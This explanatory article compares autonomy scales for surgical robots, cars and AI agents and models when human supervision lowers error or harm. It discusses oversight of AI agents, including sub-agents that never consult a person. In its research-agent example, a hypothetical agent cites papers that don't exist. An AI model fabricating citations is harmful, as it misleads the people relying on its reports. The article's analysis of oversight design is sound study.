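# Levels of autonomy for robots and AI agents, and whether supervised systems outperform fully autonomous ones

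## What is being compared when autonomy is called full or partial

Autonomy, in robotics and artificial intelligence, is the extent to which a system acts, by design, without a person's involvement. Systems that look alike from outside can differ greatly in autonomy. One surgical robot only steadies the surgeon's hand, while another drills by itself and gives the surgeon a foot pedal to intervene. AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to take actions such as opening web pages or running code, vary in the same way. A programmer may approve every command an agent proposes, or give it a job in the evening and read the result the next morning. Engineers, doctors and regulators have ranked these arrangements on many different numbered scales, usually with full human control at the bottom and full autonomy at the top. The dispute that matters most in practice is whether machines at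 the upper end of that range, which do the work themselves, get better results with a supervisor, meaning a person who approves, watches, corrects or stops them.

### A robot that drills past a nerve

*Robotic middle ear access for cochlear implantation* (Caversaccio, Wimmer and colleagues, 2019) describes a trial in Bern of nine operations to fit a cochlear implant, a device that restores some hearing by stimulating the inner ear electrically. Surgeons normally reach the inner ear by removing a broad area of bone behind the outer ear. The robot drilled a narrow tunnel instead. The tunnel had to pass between two nerves, one of which controls the facial muscles. The team accepted only patients whose anatomy left room for a 0.4 mm margin between the drill and that nerve.

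A surgeon, a neuroradiologist and an engineer first marked the nerves on a CT scan and chose the path. The robot drilled to 3 mm short of the facial nerve and backed away. The team then put a titanium rod in the hole, scanned the head again and measured how close the tunnel would come to the nerve. The surgeon decided whether the robot would continue. When the robot continued, it advanced half a millimetre at a time while electrodes in the face muscles monitored the nerve for irritation. The surgeon opened the inner ear and inserted the implant by hand, and the patient had another CT scan the next day.

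The robot completed the tunnel in six of the nine patients. In the other three, the surgeon switched to the conventional operation because one tunnel ran too close to the facial nerve, another ran too close to the ear canal, and the scanner could not produce the image the trial required for the third patient. All nine received their implant, and none lost facial nerve function.

Caversaccio and colleagues call the drilling "task-autonomous", which seems fair, since nobody steered the drill. But a single term for the whole operation leaves out most of what people did. People chose the path, the surgeon decided at the halfway point whether to continue, and the same surgeon stood ready to finish the operation by other means.

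### Autonomy, automation, capability and authority

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as the developer's design decision about how far an agent runs without its user. Capability, or how well the system does the task, is separate. A mediocre program that runs unattended on a small, well-defined job therefore has much more autonomy than a very able agent that must consult its user before each action.

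Authority is a separate matter of which files, accounts, tools or parts of a patient's body the system may use or act on. Feng and colleagues call a similar idea "agency". In their example, an agent that can call only a calculator but runs all day in the background with no one watching has high autonomy and almost no authority. An agent that has dozens of tools but keeps asking for feedback has low autonomy and a lot of authority.

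Automation is the broadest of these terms and means that a machine does work people used to do. Testini, Hernández-Orallo and Pacchiardi (2025) point out in *Measuring Data Science Automation* that the machine need not do the work the way a person did. Electric street lighting, for example, replaced lamplighters without using robots that climbed ladders. A report that a job is 90% automated therefore doesn't show whether a person supervises the machine.

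The distinctions matter because developers often change several of these things at once. If a company removes the approval step from its agent and gives the agent access to customers' payment details in the same week, a later accident does not show which change caused it.

*Automation in Dentistry with Mechanical Drills and Lasers for Implant Osteotomy* describes "fully automated" robots for placing dental implants, but adds that a clinician must still approve both the plan and its execution. This is supervised semi-autonomy, in which the system carries out all or part of the task while a person must approve steps, watch, or stand ready to take over. Full autonomy means that no one has to do any of these things during the task, within the limits the system was given, which can be very narrow.

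### When supervision happens, and who takes over

A supervisor can act before an action (prior approval), during it (live monitoring) or after it (later audit). The Bern team did all three. The surgeon decided at the halfway point whether to approve the most dangerous stretch, the electrodes provided live monitoring, and a scan the next day served as the audit.

Writers on AI often call the three arrangements human in the loop, on the loop and over the loop. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the trade-offs of each. Approving every decision gives the strongest control, but it is slow, and people start approving without proper checks when there are too many decisions. Monitoring preserves the system's speed, but people become less vigilant over time. Reviewing aggregate performance works at any volume but finds harm to individuals late. An audit can therefore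 do little for the person already harmed, but it can help prevent later harm by leading someone to change the plan, retrain the model or withdraw the system.

People rarely approve every step an AI agent takes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems by Pan and colleagues, which found that 68% ran at most ten steps before a person intervened.

Whenever supervision happens, the overseer must both understand when to act and have the means to do so. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) stress both requirements in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, which defines human oversight as deliberate monitoring and intervention to reduce risk. Understanding when to act is hard in keyhole drilling because the surgeon cannot see whether the drill is clear of the nerve and has to rely on instruments (*Prospective Validation of Facial Nerve Monitoring to Prevent Nerve Damage*).

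Those instruments can share a mistake with the system they check. *Retrospective evaluation of Facial nerve monitoring to prevent nerve damage* (Abari, Matulic and colleagues, 2025) covers 33 patients who had the same type of robotic operation. In one of them, the scan put the tunnel 0.415 mm from the facial nerve, just inside the permitted margin. Electrical stimulation from inside the tunnel suggested that the nerve was nearer, and the surgeon stopped. Someone had marked the nerve's outline incorrectly in the planning software, and the true distance was 0.290 mm. The error carried over into the scan-based measurement but did not affect the electrical test, which did not depend on the plan.

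The remaining term, fallback, means whoever or whatever must bring the task to a safe state when the system fails or reaches its limits. CCAM Taxonomy's *Driving automation fallback* (2025), an entry in a glossary for automated vehicles, allows either a person to take over the driving or the system itself to reach a "minimal risk condition", such as a stop at the roadside. CCAM Taxonomy's *Dynamic driving task fallback* gives the example of a car that can reach this condition by pulling onto an empty shoulder, but cannot reach it on a road without one. Such a car is not fully autonomous because it still needs a person ready to take over, even if that person need not watch the road. In Bern, the fallback was the surgeon and the conventional operation, though a drill can also stop and wait, unlike a car at speed.

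### The four arms of a fair comparison

To find out whether supervision helps, a study would ideally put the same cases through four arms:

- a person working alone;
- a person with assistance, who does the task and uses the machine's guidance or suggestions;
- the system with a supervisor;
- the same system without a supervisor.

Only the difference between the last two measures what the supervisor contributes. Everything else must stay the same in both arms, including the system's authority and its automatic checks. If the unsupervised version of the Bern robot had neither the surgeon nor the nerve electrodes, the study would mostly measure the value of the electrodes. A fairer comparison would keep the electrodes and have the robot stop automatically when the signal crossed a threshold.

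Most of the published enthusiasm for medical robots rests on a different comparison. *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer-Assisted Implant Surgery* (Jorba-Garcia, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports that robots place dental implants closer to the planned position than other methods do, including placement without computer guidance. With the most autonomous of these robots, the surgeon first shows the arm the path into and out of the mouth. The robot then repeats the movement, drills and places the implant while the surgeon supervises and can intervene with a pedal or buttons, so the reported accuracy is that of a robot and a supervisor together.

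That result could occur whether the supervisor reduces errors or adds them. Suppose, for illustration, that surgeons misplace 10% of implants and supervised robots misplace 4%. The supervisor halves the errors if the robot alone would misplace 8%, but doubles them if it would misplace 2%. The study would produce the same result in both cases, and a larger study of the same design would not show which is true.

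Evaluations of AI tend instead to test the unsupervised system and omit the supervised one. Testini and colleagues surveyed tests of AI systems for data science and found that most examine either an assistant following a person's instructions or an agent working alone, with little in between. There is evidence against inferring an agent's supervised performance from its score when working alone. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a measurement called READY, in which two systems working alone differed in accuracy by 0.3 percentage points, but one needed 39.2% human review and the other 29.6% to reach the same 76% reliability.

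Good results from assistance also don't show that supervised systems outperform fully autonomous ones. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) notes that for certain tasks people decide more accurately when a system narrows their choice to a few proposed answers, but the person is still doing the task. It reports mixed findings on whether people and systems together reliably beat either one alone, and quotes critics who think the evidence is lacking.

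The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) calls human oversight effective when it has a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes". Taken literally, this means outcomes must be better than they would have been without the oversight, and a human supervisor's signature on every decision does not establish that.

### The break-even condition

A supervisor can correct some of the system's errors but can also turn some of its correct actions into errors. Supervision lowers the error rate only if the supervisor corrects more errors than they introduce, and a small model makes this precise.

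Let the system err on a share *p* of its actions. Let *d* be the detection rate, the share of those errors that the supervisor notices and corrects, and let *f* be the wrong-override rate, the share of the system's correct actions that the supervisor changes for the worse. Without a supervisor the error rate is *p*. With one, the errors that remain are the missed ones plus the new ones:

*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)*f*

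This is smaller than *p* only if

*pd* > (1 − *p*)*f*

or, solving for *p*, only if the system errs more often than *f*/(*d* + *f*).

A supervisor who catches 60% of errors and spoils 2% of correct actions (*d* = 0.6, *f* = 0.02) lowers a system's error rate from 10% to 5.8%, but raises a 1% error rate to 2.4%. This supervisor reduces errors only if the system's own error rate is above about 3.2%.

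In the second case, where the machine errs 1% of the time, better detection alone would not make supervision reduce errors. A supervisor who caught every error but wrongly overrode 2% of correct actions would raise the error rate from 1% to just under 2%, because nearly all of the machine's actions are correct and could be wrongly overridden.

The model so far treats all errors as equally harmful, which is rarely true. Suppose a missed error does *k* times the harm of a wrong override. Supervision then reduces total harm if *kpd* > (1 − *p*)*f*, and the break-even error rate becomes *f*/(*kd* + *f*). With *k* = 10, the break-even rate falls from 3.2% to about 0.33%. The table uses the same supervisor throughout and counts a wrong override as one unit of harm and an uncorrected system error as ten.

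| System's errors per 1,000 actions | Errors left with a supervisor | Harm without a supervisor | Harm with a supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 58 | 1,000 | 418 |
| 50 | 39 | 500 | 219 |
| 10 | 24 | 100 | 60 |
| 1 | 20 | 10 | 24 |

At ten errors per 1,000 actions, the supervisor more than doubles the number of errors but cuts the harm by two fifths. Two people could agree on every figure in that row and still disagree about whether to keep the supervisor, if one judges by the number of errors and the other by the harm.

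In the Bern operations, the harm ratio was probably well above ten, because a needless stop led to the conventional operation, the standard treatment, while a missed error could have paralysed half of a patient's face. The ratio can also fall below one when the intervention itself is dangerous, as with needless hard braking in fast traffic. If a wrong override does ten times the harm of a missed error, this supervisor helps only when the system errs more than a quarter of the time.

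*Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) applied similar reasoning earlier, in a rule for choosing whether a person or a machine should detect failures. The rule also weighs misses and false alarms by how serious each error is and how likely a failure is to occur.

### What the model assumes

The values 0.6 and 0.02 were chosen for easy arithmetic and are not measurements. The model illustrates what would decide the dispute, and its results depend on several of its assumptions.

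The worked example assumes that the supervisor fully corrects every error she catches. A review by the research organisation MITRE describes an older analysis by Curry and Gai, who divided the response to a failure into detecting, identifying and correcting it, and noted that people can go wrong at each step. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports how people did at the last step when they answered questions after seeing an AI model's two best candidate answers. On the questions where the model was least confident, people who rejected a wrong suggestion then gave the right answer only 28.9% of the time. If the supervisor corrected only half of the errors she noticed, *d* would drop from 0.6 to 0.3 and the break-even error rate, counting all errors equally, would rise from 3.2% to about 6.3%.

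The model also treats *d* and *f* as if a designer could set each of them separately. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to oversight. The theory treats the ability to tell good outputs from bad ones as separate from the general readiness to raise an alarm. Telling a supervisor to be more suspicious changes the readiness, and tends to raise *d* and *f* together. Break-even depends on the ratio of *d* to *f*. When all errors count equally, *d* must be at least 9 times *f* if the system errs 10% of the time, and at least 99 times *f* if it errs 1% of the time. In the worked example, *d* is 30 times *f*.

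How often people override a system is a poor guide to whether they help. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives an example in which joint accuracy could be anything from 33.3% to 100%. The figures fit a system that is right two times in three and a person who overrides one recommendation in three. Joint accuracy would be 100% if every override corrected an error, and 33.3% if every override replaced a correct recommendation with a wrong one.

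The least realistic assumption is probably that *d* and *f* stay the same whatever the value of *p*. There is evidence that people catch a smaller share of errors as machines become more reliable, which would make supervision worse at low error rates than it is in the table. But people who trust a machine may also interfere with it less, which would have the opposite effect.

The model also leaves out the time that supervision takes. In the operating theatre, the Bern team spent an average of 54 minutes on imaging and analysis at the halfway point, about twice as long as all of the robot's drilling took.

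Finally, someone has to decide what counts as an error, and the three operations that the Bern surgeon took over show how hard this can be. The team opened the bone and confirmed under the microscope that the drill's path had cleared the facial nerve in all three, so the stops look like wrong overrides if only the nerve matters. But two of them were correct by the safety margins, and the third followed from a rule about missing images that had nothing to do with the drilling. The figure *p* stands for what the robot would have done to these patients if it had carried on, which no one knows.

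## Scales of autonomy for machines and medical robots

Caversaccio and colleagues called the drilling in Bern "task-autonomous", which is nearly the name of Level 2 on the scale that most writers on surgical robots now use. On the scale for cars, Level 2 means that the car steers and controls its speed while the driver keeps watching the road. On the oldest of the well-known scales, Level 2 means that a computer lists the options and a person chooses and acts. The meanings differ because the scales rank different things: who chooses an action, who carries it out, who watches it, or who takes over when it goes wrong.

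### Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control undersea vehicles and mechanical arms. Divers were already working near the greatest depths they could safely reach, and nobody could yet build a robot that could do an unfamiliar job on the seabed by itself, so engineers were looking for ways to divide the work between a person on the surface and a computer.

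SUPERMAN, an experimental system at MIT in the same years, illustrates such a division. An operator could teach its arm to take a nut off a bolt by storing commands to grip the nut, turn it half a turn, and pull. If the pull met more than a set resistance, which meant the nut was still on the thread, the arm turned it again. The operator could then start the whole routine with one button and take back control at any moment by pulling on the control stick or pressing a stop button.

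Sheridan and Verplank ranked the possible divisions in ten levels. Later writers usually quote a wording from 2000, which the table paraphrases.

| Level | The computer | The person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Makes every decision and takes every action |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | Chooses and acts |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Chooses and acts |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Accepts or rejects it, and acts |
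| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Approves or refuses |
| 6 | Waits a limited time, then acts | Can veto the action during that time |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Learns of the action afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and reports if the person asks | Has to ask |
| 9 | Acts, and reports if its own rules call for it | Learns only what the computer passes on |
| 10 | Decides and acts | Has no part |

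A distracted supervisor holds up the work at Level 5 but lets the action go ahead at Level 6. Levels 7 to 9 allow only a later audit, with less information for the auditor at each level. The scale barely covers live monitoring, since no level describes a person who watches an action under way and stops it partway, as SUPERMAN's operator could.

The ten levels mostly rank systems by who decides, and they fit poorly when one party decides and the other does the work. In the nut routine, the person planned everything and the machine carried it out. This is Level 1 in the original 1978 wording, where the person does the whole job up to handing it to the computer to implement. In the later wording, a person at Level 1 also takes every action, so the nut routine has no obvious place. Most surgical robots that cut or drill by themselves are hard to place for the same reason.

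### Separate levels for separate parts of a task

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Each function has its own level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic. The Bern robot would be high on carrying out the action and low on selecting it, which the surgeon did.

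Parasuraman and his co-authors meant the model as a guide for designers. They started from the observation that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. A designer using the model therefore first asks how a given level of automation would affect the performance of the people involved, then considers how reliable the automation is and how serious its mistakes would be. The best level may differ from one function to the next. In a control room, for instance, it could make sense to automate data gathering completely and leave the choice of response to an operator.

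The drawback is that this produces a profile, which is much harder to put into a regulation or a sales brochure than a single number. Ten levels for each of the four functions would give 10,000 possible profiles.

### The driving scale

Carmakers and regulators mostly use SAE J3016, a standard that the engineering association SAE International first published in 2014. Its six levels depend on what the person in the car still has to do.

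At Level 0 the driver does all the driving, perhaps helped by warnings or momentary emergency braking. At Level 1 the system either steers or controls the speed. At Level 2 it does both, but the driver must watch the road the whole time and correct the system when necessary. At Level 3 the system monitors the road, and the driver may look away but is still the fallback and must take over when the system requests it. At Level 4 the system is also the fallback.

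Level 5 differs from Level 4 only in the conditions the system can handle. A Level 4 system works only under conditions its maker has specified, such as certain streets in dry weather, while a Level 5 system works wherever a human driver could. A driverless taxi that serves a single district is therefore at Level 4, even if it is fully autonomous there.

SAE's levels apply to the feature in use, so the same car can be at Level 2 on the motorway and at Level 0 once the driver switches the system off.

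### The medical scale

Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017), in *Medical robotics*, observed that cars had defined levels of autonomy while medical robots had none, and proposed six levels as "one possible framework". *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* describes this framework as still the field's main point of reference. Its numbering follows the pattern of the driving scale, so readers could easily assume the two are equivalent.

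| Level | The driver (SAE J3016) | The clinician or user (Yang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Does all the driving | Commands every movement of the robot |
| 1 | Drives, with help in steering or speed | Keeps continuous control while the robot guides or restrains the tool |
| 2 | Watches the road while the system steers and controls speed | Starts a task, such as a row of stitches, then monitors and intervenes if needed |
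| 3 | May look away but must take over on request | Chooses or approves a strategy that the robot has generated |
| 4 | Has no duty under the specified conditions | Supervises a robot that makes medical decisions |
| 5 | Has no duty anywhere | Has no duty |

The driving and medical scales roughly agree up to Level 2 but differ above it. On the driving scale, the person's duties keep shrinking as the level rises. On the medical scale, supervision seems to return at Level 4 after easing at Level 3. Yang and colleagues write that a surgical robot at Level 3 can perform a task "without close oversight", but they compare a Level 4 robot to a trainee surgeon who operates under a senior one.

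The likely reason is that the ranking criterion changes partway up the scale. Levels 0 to 2 are ranked by who moves the tool and whether the person controls it continuously or only starts and stops it. From Level 3, the ranking depends on who makes the plan. A robot that also makes medical decisions gives a supervisor more to check, so there is some reason to require more supervision at Level 4. As a result, a Level 4 surgical robot has a supervisor, unlike a Level 4 car.

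Even within medicine, a single level can cover very different arrangements. One Level 3 example is a powered artificial leg that senses the wearer's wish to move and adjusts without the wearer's attention, so it is hard to say that the wearer approves a strategy. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that Level 3 may raise quite different technical and regulatory problems for home-help robots and surgical robots.

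They were mainly concerned with regulation. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices but leaves the practice of medicine to the profession, and a robot at Level 5, or possibly Level 4, would be a device that practices medicine. They suggested, among other things, that the FDA certify the robot's design and that medical bodies license the robot as they license surgeons. They also cited a survey that put the average cost of bringing a device to market at about $31 million through the FDA's usual route for moderate-risk devices, which relies on similarity to a device already on sale, and at $94 million through the stricter route for high-risk devices.

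### What the FDA has cleared

Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, searched 37,981 records in FDA databases and identified 49 surgical robots cleared between 2015 and 2023. They rated 42 (86%) at Level 1, four (8%) at Level 2, three (6%) at Level 3 and none higher, using their own version of the medical scale.

The three robots at Level 3 mill bone for knee and hip implants, take prostate biopsies and harvest hair follicles for transplants. At that level the robot proposes a plan for the individual patient, the surgeon selects or revises it, and the robot carries it out. One Level 2 robot removes prostate tissue with a jet of water. Lee and colleagues point out that at both levels the surgeon must review and decide what the robot will do before it acts.

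Since 2015 the FDA has preferred the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices", to stress that the surgeon directly and continuously controls every one it has cleared. If Lee and colleagues rated the 49 robots correctly, seven of them have more autonomy than that description implies.

Some of those ratings are debatable. Lee and colleagues rated each robot by its most autonomous function, whereas SAE rates the feature in use. One of their Level 2 robots, a system for heart and blood-vessel procedures, has a set of automated movements, but the doctor steers it with a joystick. Another is a hand-held bone tool that compensates for movements of the surgeon's hand, which sounds close to the tremor filtering they place at Level 1. Moving these two down would halve the Level 2 group, but Level 1 would still predominate after any such change.

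The figures also count robot models, so they do not show how many operations robots perform at each level. They leave out radiation therapy, which involves no incision, and they stop in December 2023. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* still relies on them to describe the state of the market.

A count of American clearances probably understates how far task autonomy has spread, at least in dentistry. Jorba-Garcia and colleagues list ten dental implant robots, including prototypes and one that its maker expects to launch in 2027. Six of the ten are at Level 2, and China's regulator has approved four of those. The only robot on the list with FDA clearance is at Level 1.

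Lee and colleagues found clinical testing data for only 19 of the 49 American robots: all three at Level 3, three of the four at Level 2, and 13 of the 42 at Level 1. The FDA cleared 44 of the 49 by the similarity route, which usually rests on laboratory and bench tests. Lee and colleagues worry that a chain of such clearances, each for a device slightly different from the last, could lead to a much more complex machine that nobody has tested from scratch.

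### A dental implant robot on three scales

An active dental robot's position on Sheridan and Verplank's scale depends on which decision one rates. This kind of robot enters the mouth, drills and places the implant while the clinician supervises with a foot pedal. The choice of where the implant will go rates near the bottom of the scale, because the clinician makes it by positioning a virtual implant on a scan of the jaw. Once the drilling has begun, the robot continues unless the clinician intervenes. This resembles Level 6, except that the clinician uses the pedal to interrupt a movement rather than veto it in advance.

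The model of Parasuraman and colleagues describes the robot more clearly. Its level of automation is high for acquiring information, since cameras track the drill and the jaw and sensors measure the force on the tool. It is fairly high for analysis, because the computer works out the drill's position relative to the plan and can infer the bone's hardness. It is low for selecting the action, which the clinician has done beforehand, and high for carrying it out.

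The same robot is at Level 2 on Yang and colleagues' scale. This level indicates that the robot performs a task under supervision, but not that it has almost no influence on the plan.

Semi-active dental robots are harder to classify because the clinician moves the arm into and out of the mouth by hand, but the robot does the drilling. Yang and colleagues assign Level 1 when a person controls the robot continuously and Level 2 when a person only starts and stops it. Jorba-Garcia and colleagues rate these robots Level 2, which fits the drilling, but a rating based on the arm's movement could be Level 1.

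Inconsistent terms add to the confusion. Jorba-Garcia and colleagues describe Level 1 robots as "collaborative or passive", yet they class several robots described as "collaborative" as semi-active and Level 2. In knee surgery, "semi-active" means that the surgeon makes the cuts while the robot keeps the tool within limits. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The evolution of robotics*, place the Mako robot, which works this way, at Level 1. A semi-active robot can therefore be Level 1 in knee surgery and Level 2 in oral surgery, and two reviewers could disagree about the level because they have different machines in mind.

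### One machine, several numbers

The levels assigned to better-known robots also vary between scales. The da Vinci, the most widely used surgical robot, reproduces the movements a surgeon makes at a console. Liu and colleagues put it at Level 0, and *Clinical applications of artificial intelligence in robotic surgery* puts robots of this type at the same level. Lee and colleagues reserve Level 0 for operations without a robot, which puts the da Vinci at Level 1.

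*Autonomy in Surgical Robotics*, a review by Attanasio, Scaglioni and colleagues (2021), shows the Mako at two levels of autonomy. It describes the commercially available platforms as having no autonomy and pictures the Mako among them, then uses the Mako to illustrate Level 1.

Ratings differ most for robots that mill bone by themselves. Liu and colleagues place ROBODOC, an early example, at Level 2. Lee and colleagues place the TSolution One, from the company that also sold ROBODOC, at Level 3. *Surgery 4.0* rates this kind of milling as Level 4, along with laser eye surgery. All three sources describe a robot that removes bone according to a plan the surgeon has approved, while the surgeon watches.

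| Robot | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Da Vinci and similar | Liu and colleagues | Lee and colleagues | | | |
| Mako | Attanasio and colleagues | Attanasio and colleagues; Liu and colleagues | | | |
| Bone-milling robots | | | Liu and colleagues | Lee and colleagues | *Surgery 4.0* |

The bone-milling ratings seem to be based on different features. Level 2 fits a machine that follows programmed instructions, Level 3 takes account of software that drafts a plan for the individual patient, and Level 4 appears to reflect that the robot alone cuts the tissue. Attanasio and colleagues call behaviour automatic when it is predictable and adapts only slightly to circumstances, and autonomous when the machine can replan after a large change. By that test, a robot milling a fixed cavity is mostly automatic, even if the surgeon hardly touches it.

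A coarser scale avoids much of this disagreement. Yip and Das (2017), in *Robot Autonomy for Surgery*, use four steps: direct control by the surgeon, control shared between surgeon and robot, supervised autonomy and full autonomy. They put ROBODOC under supervised autonomy, and the disputed ratings from 2 to 4 would all fall there too. This grouping is arguably more useful for judging whether a supervisor improves results, because a surgeon approves and watches in all these cases. The scale also has borderline cases, and Yip and Das list one research robot under three of the four steps.

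Yip and Das also see little technical reason for the surgeon to hold the Mako's tool. They attribute the arrangement mainly to the FDA's approval process and to how much of the operation people thought it was safe to hand over. This is a reason not to treat a robot's level of autonomy as a measure of its skill.

### Whether numbered levels are worth having

In 2012 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, recommended that the department stop debating levels of autonomy. It argued in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* that levels focus attention on the computer, when designers should be thinking about how the computer and its operator work together. The right division of work between them may also change several times during a mission, and a single number for the whole machine cannot show those changes.

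In *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) list as a myth the idea that levels of autonomy are useful for planning the development of such systems. They argue that autonomy has at least two dimensions, self-sufficiency (whether the machine can manage without help) and self-directedness (whether it is free of outside control). Increasing a machine's self-directedness without the self-sufficiency to match is dangerous, but a one-dimensional scale may record it as progress.

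A higher level of driving automation can make the driver's job harder, because it changes the work as well as reducing it. At Level 2, the driver is supposed to be watching already when something goes wrong. At Level 3, the driver may be reading when the system asks them to take over, and then has to work out what is happening and take the wheel.

Defenders of levels can answer that people need to know what is expected of them, and that a short label is better than a profile nobody reads. Lee and colleagues adapted the medical scale partly to clarify which tasks belong to the surgeon and which to the robot, for training and legal liability. According to Attanasio and colleagues, the da Vinci's maker has been able to argue that the surgeon bears all responsibility unless the robot has a technical fault, because the robot makes no decisions. They link this defense to the fact that only two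 of more than 3,000 lawsuits against the company had reached trial by 2016, although later suits over staff training were settled.

The answer is persuasive for the driving scale, whose levels are built around duties, so a driver who knows that a system is at Level 2 knows to keep watching. It is weaker for the medical scale. A surgeon using a bone-milling robot has to approve the plan, watch the cutting and stop it if necessary, whether a reviewer calls the robot Level 2, 3 or 4, so the number adds little to a plain statement of those duties. The number also doesn't indicate how dangerous the operation is, because risk depends on the procedure, as Lee and colleagues concede.

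Some recent medical writers prefer a plain description of a system's autonomy instead. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* proposes reporting separately what the robot can do, what the AI can recommend, how far the work can proceed without input, and who sets the goals and can override the system. *The robotic PIANO* recommends an entry for each automated function, listing its required conditions, possible failures, handover plan and accountable supervisor. For the dental robot, the entry on drilling would name the clinician at the pedal and describe what she should do if the patient moves, the cameras lose sight of the drill or the arm stops halfway into the bone.

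## Scales of autonomy for AI agents

A dental robot has so few functions that they can be listed one by one. Nobody could write a complete list for an AI agent that writes and runs its own code, so designers of scales for agents have had to rank other things. Some rank the user's role or the AI's role. Others score several properties separately or inspect the agent's code.

### What changes when the machine is software

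Companies do not agree on what an agent is. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) quotes OpenAI, which calls agents "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and Anthropic, which stresses that a language model directs the work and chooses its own tools. A program that chooses its tools but stops for approval after every step seems to fit Anthropic's definition better than OpenAI's. Feng and colleagues use a broader definition that covers both, counting any software that uses an AI model to take actions as an agent.

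Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring AI agent autonomy* that an agent that can run code can do anything software can do, from using a website to controlling machinery. A surgical robot, by contrast, can act only on the patient in front of it, and its makers know which instruments it holds.

One person may also be responsible for many agents at once, whereas a driver has one car. Cihon and colleagues studied AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents. In some AutoGen systems, a main agent talks to the user and runs numerous sub-agents that never consult a person, and one extension can create sub-agents without a fixed limit. A user could approve everything the main agent proposes and still see little of the sub-agents' work.

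Some researchers have nevertheless adapted the driving scale with few changes. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) keeps its six levels and gives examples from outside driving. A grammar checker that only suggests corrections is at L1. A surgical robot that stitches a wound but calls the surgeon back if there is unexpected bleeding is at L3. Mirsky adds that many grammar checkers now correct errors without asking, even though their role is only to support the writer.

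*A Survey of Data Agents* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also starts from the driving scale, but its upper levels measure more than supervision. An L3 agent designs and runs a whole data analysis while a person supervises. An L4 agent works without a supervisor and must also find problems worth investigating, and an L5 agent invents new methods. An agent that cleans a company's sales records every night without supervision doesn't look for problems or invent methods, so it is hard to say whether it has reached L4.

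### Feng, McDonald and Zhang's five user roles

Feng and colleagues rank agents only by what the user does.

| Level and user's role | Who plans | Who acts | When the agent consults the user | How the user can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1, operator | The user | The user, with help on request | Before any action of its own | Controls the work throughout |
| L2, collaborator | Both | Both, often in parallel | Frequently, about progress and problems | Edits the plan or the agent's work, or takes over |
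| L3, consultant | The agent, with the user's feedback | The agent | When it needs expertise or preferences | Pauses the agent or requests changes, but may be unable to take over |
| L4, approver | The agent | The agent | When it is stuck, or before consequential actions | Approves, refuses or supplies what is missing |
| L5, observer | The agent | The agent | Never | Reads the log and can switch the agent off |

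One hypothetical example of the levels uses a single agent with the same AI model, tools and computer throughout. The user asks it for help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

At L1 the user breaks the question into parts and does the research. The agent suggests search terms when the user opens a search engine, summarises a report on request, and offers to complete lines of code when the user begins to chart a dataset.

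At L2, the agent drafts a plan and the user edits it. The user assigns the reading to the agent and handles the hypotheses and data analysis. When the agent reaches a paywall, it tells the user, who lets it skip the article. Both add findings to a shared document. If the agent keeps repeating the same search or cites papers that don't exist, the user can take over its part of the work.

At L3 the agent plans a literature review, some research questions and a search for data. The user wants to see the questions before the agent works with any data, so the agent revises the plan. Later it asks which topics to explore further and has the user check its references. The user can comment on the findings, pause the agent and have it redo a step, but cannot do the step themselves.

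At L4 the agent shows its plan but doesn't wait for comments. It chooses the research questions and the datasets, and stops only for things like a login page or an analysis tool that needs a key from the user. If the user has no key, the agent changes the analysis so that it doesn't need the tool. Before writing the report, it asks the user to confirm the format it has chosen.

At L5, the agent turns the request into a polished report with data analysis and charts, revising its own plan when it runs into obstacles. The user can follow the log but cannot correct anything while the agent works.

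Suppose the agent picks an unsuitable dataset. An L2 user could replace it, and an L3 user could object to it. At L4 the choice would probably go through, because this agent doesn't seek approval for choosing a dataset. The user would then have to find the mistake in the finished report, as at L5.

The example also shows that agents can need approval at levels other than the one named after it. An L1 agent may propose an action but must wait for permission, while an L4 agent asks only about consequential actions. Some coding agents plan an entire job themselves but ask permission before every command. Their planning fits L4 and their approvals fit L1, and the scale has no rule for which should count for more.

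L5 is narrower than what people usually mean by full autonomy, because the user can only intervene by using the off switch. An agent that needs no help but would read a message from its user partway through a task doesn't quite fit L5. If it never asks the user for anything, it doesn't fit L4 either.

Another difficulty is that the user does not have to be a person. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the request, so a chatbot that passes a medical question to a specialist agent becomes that agent's user. An agent could therefore be at L4 with another AI as its approver and no human supervisor. To find out whether a person supervises such a system, one has to trace the requests back to a human and check what that human approves.

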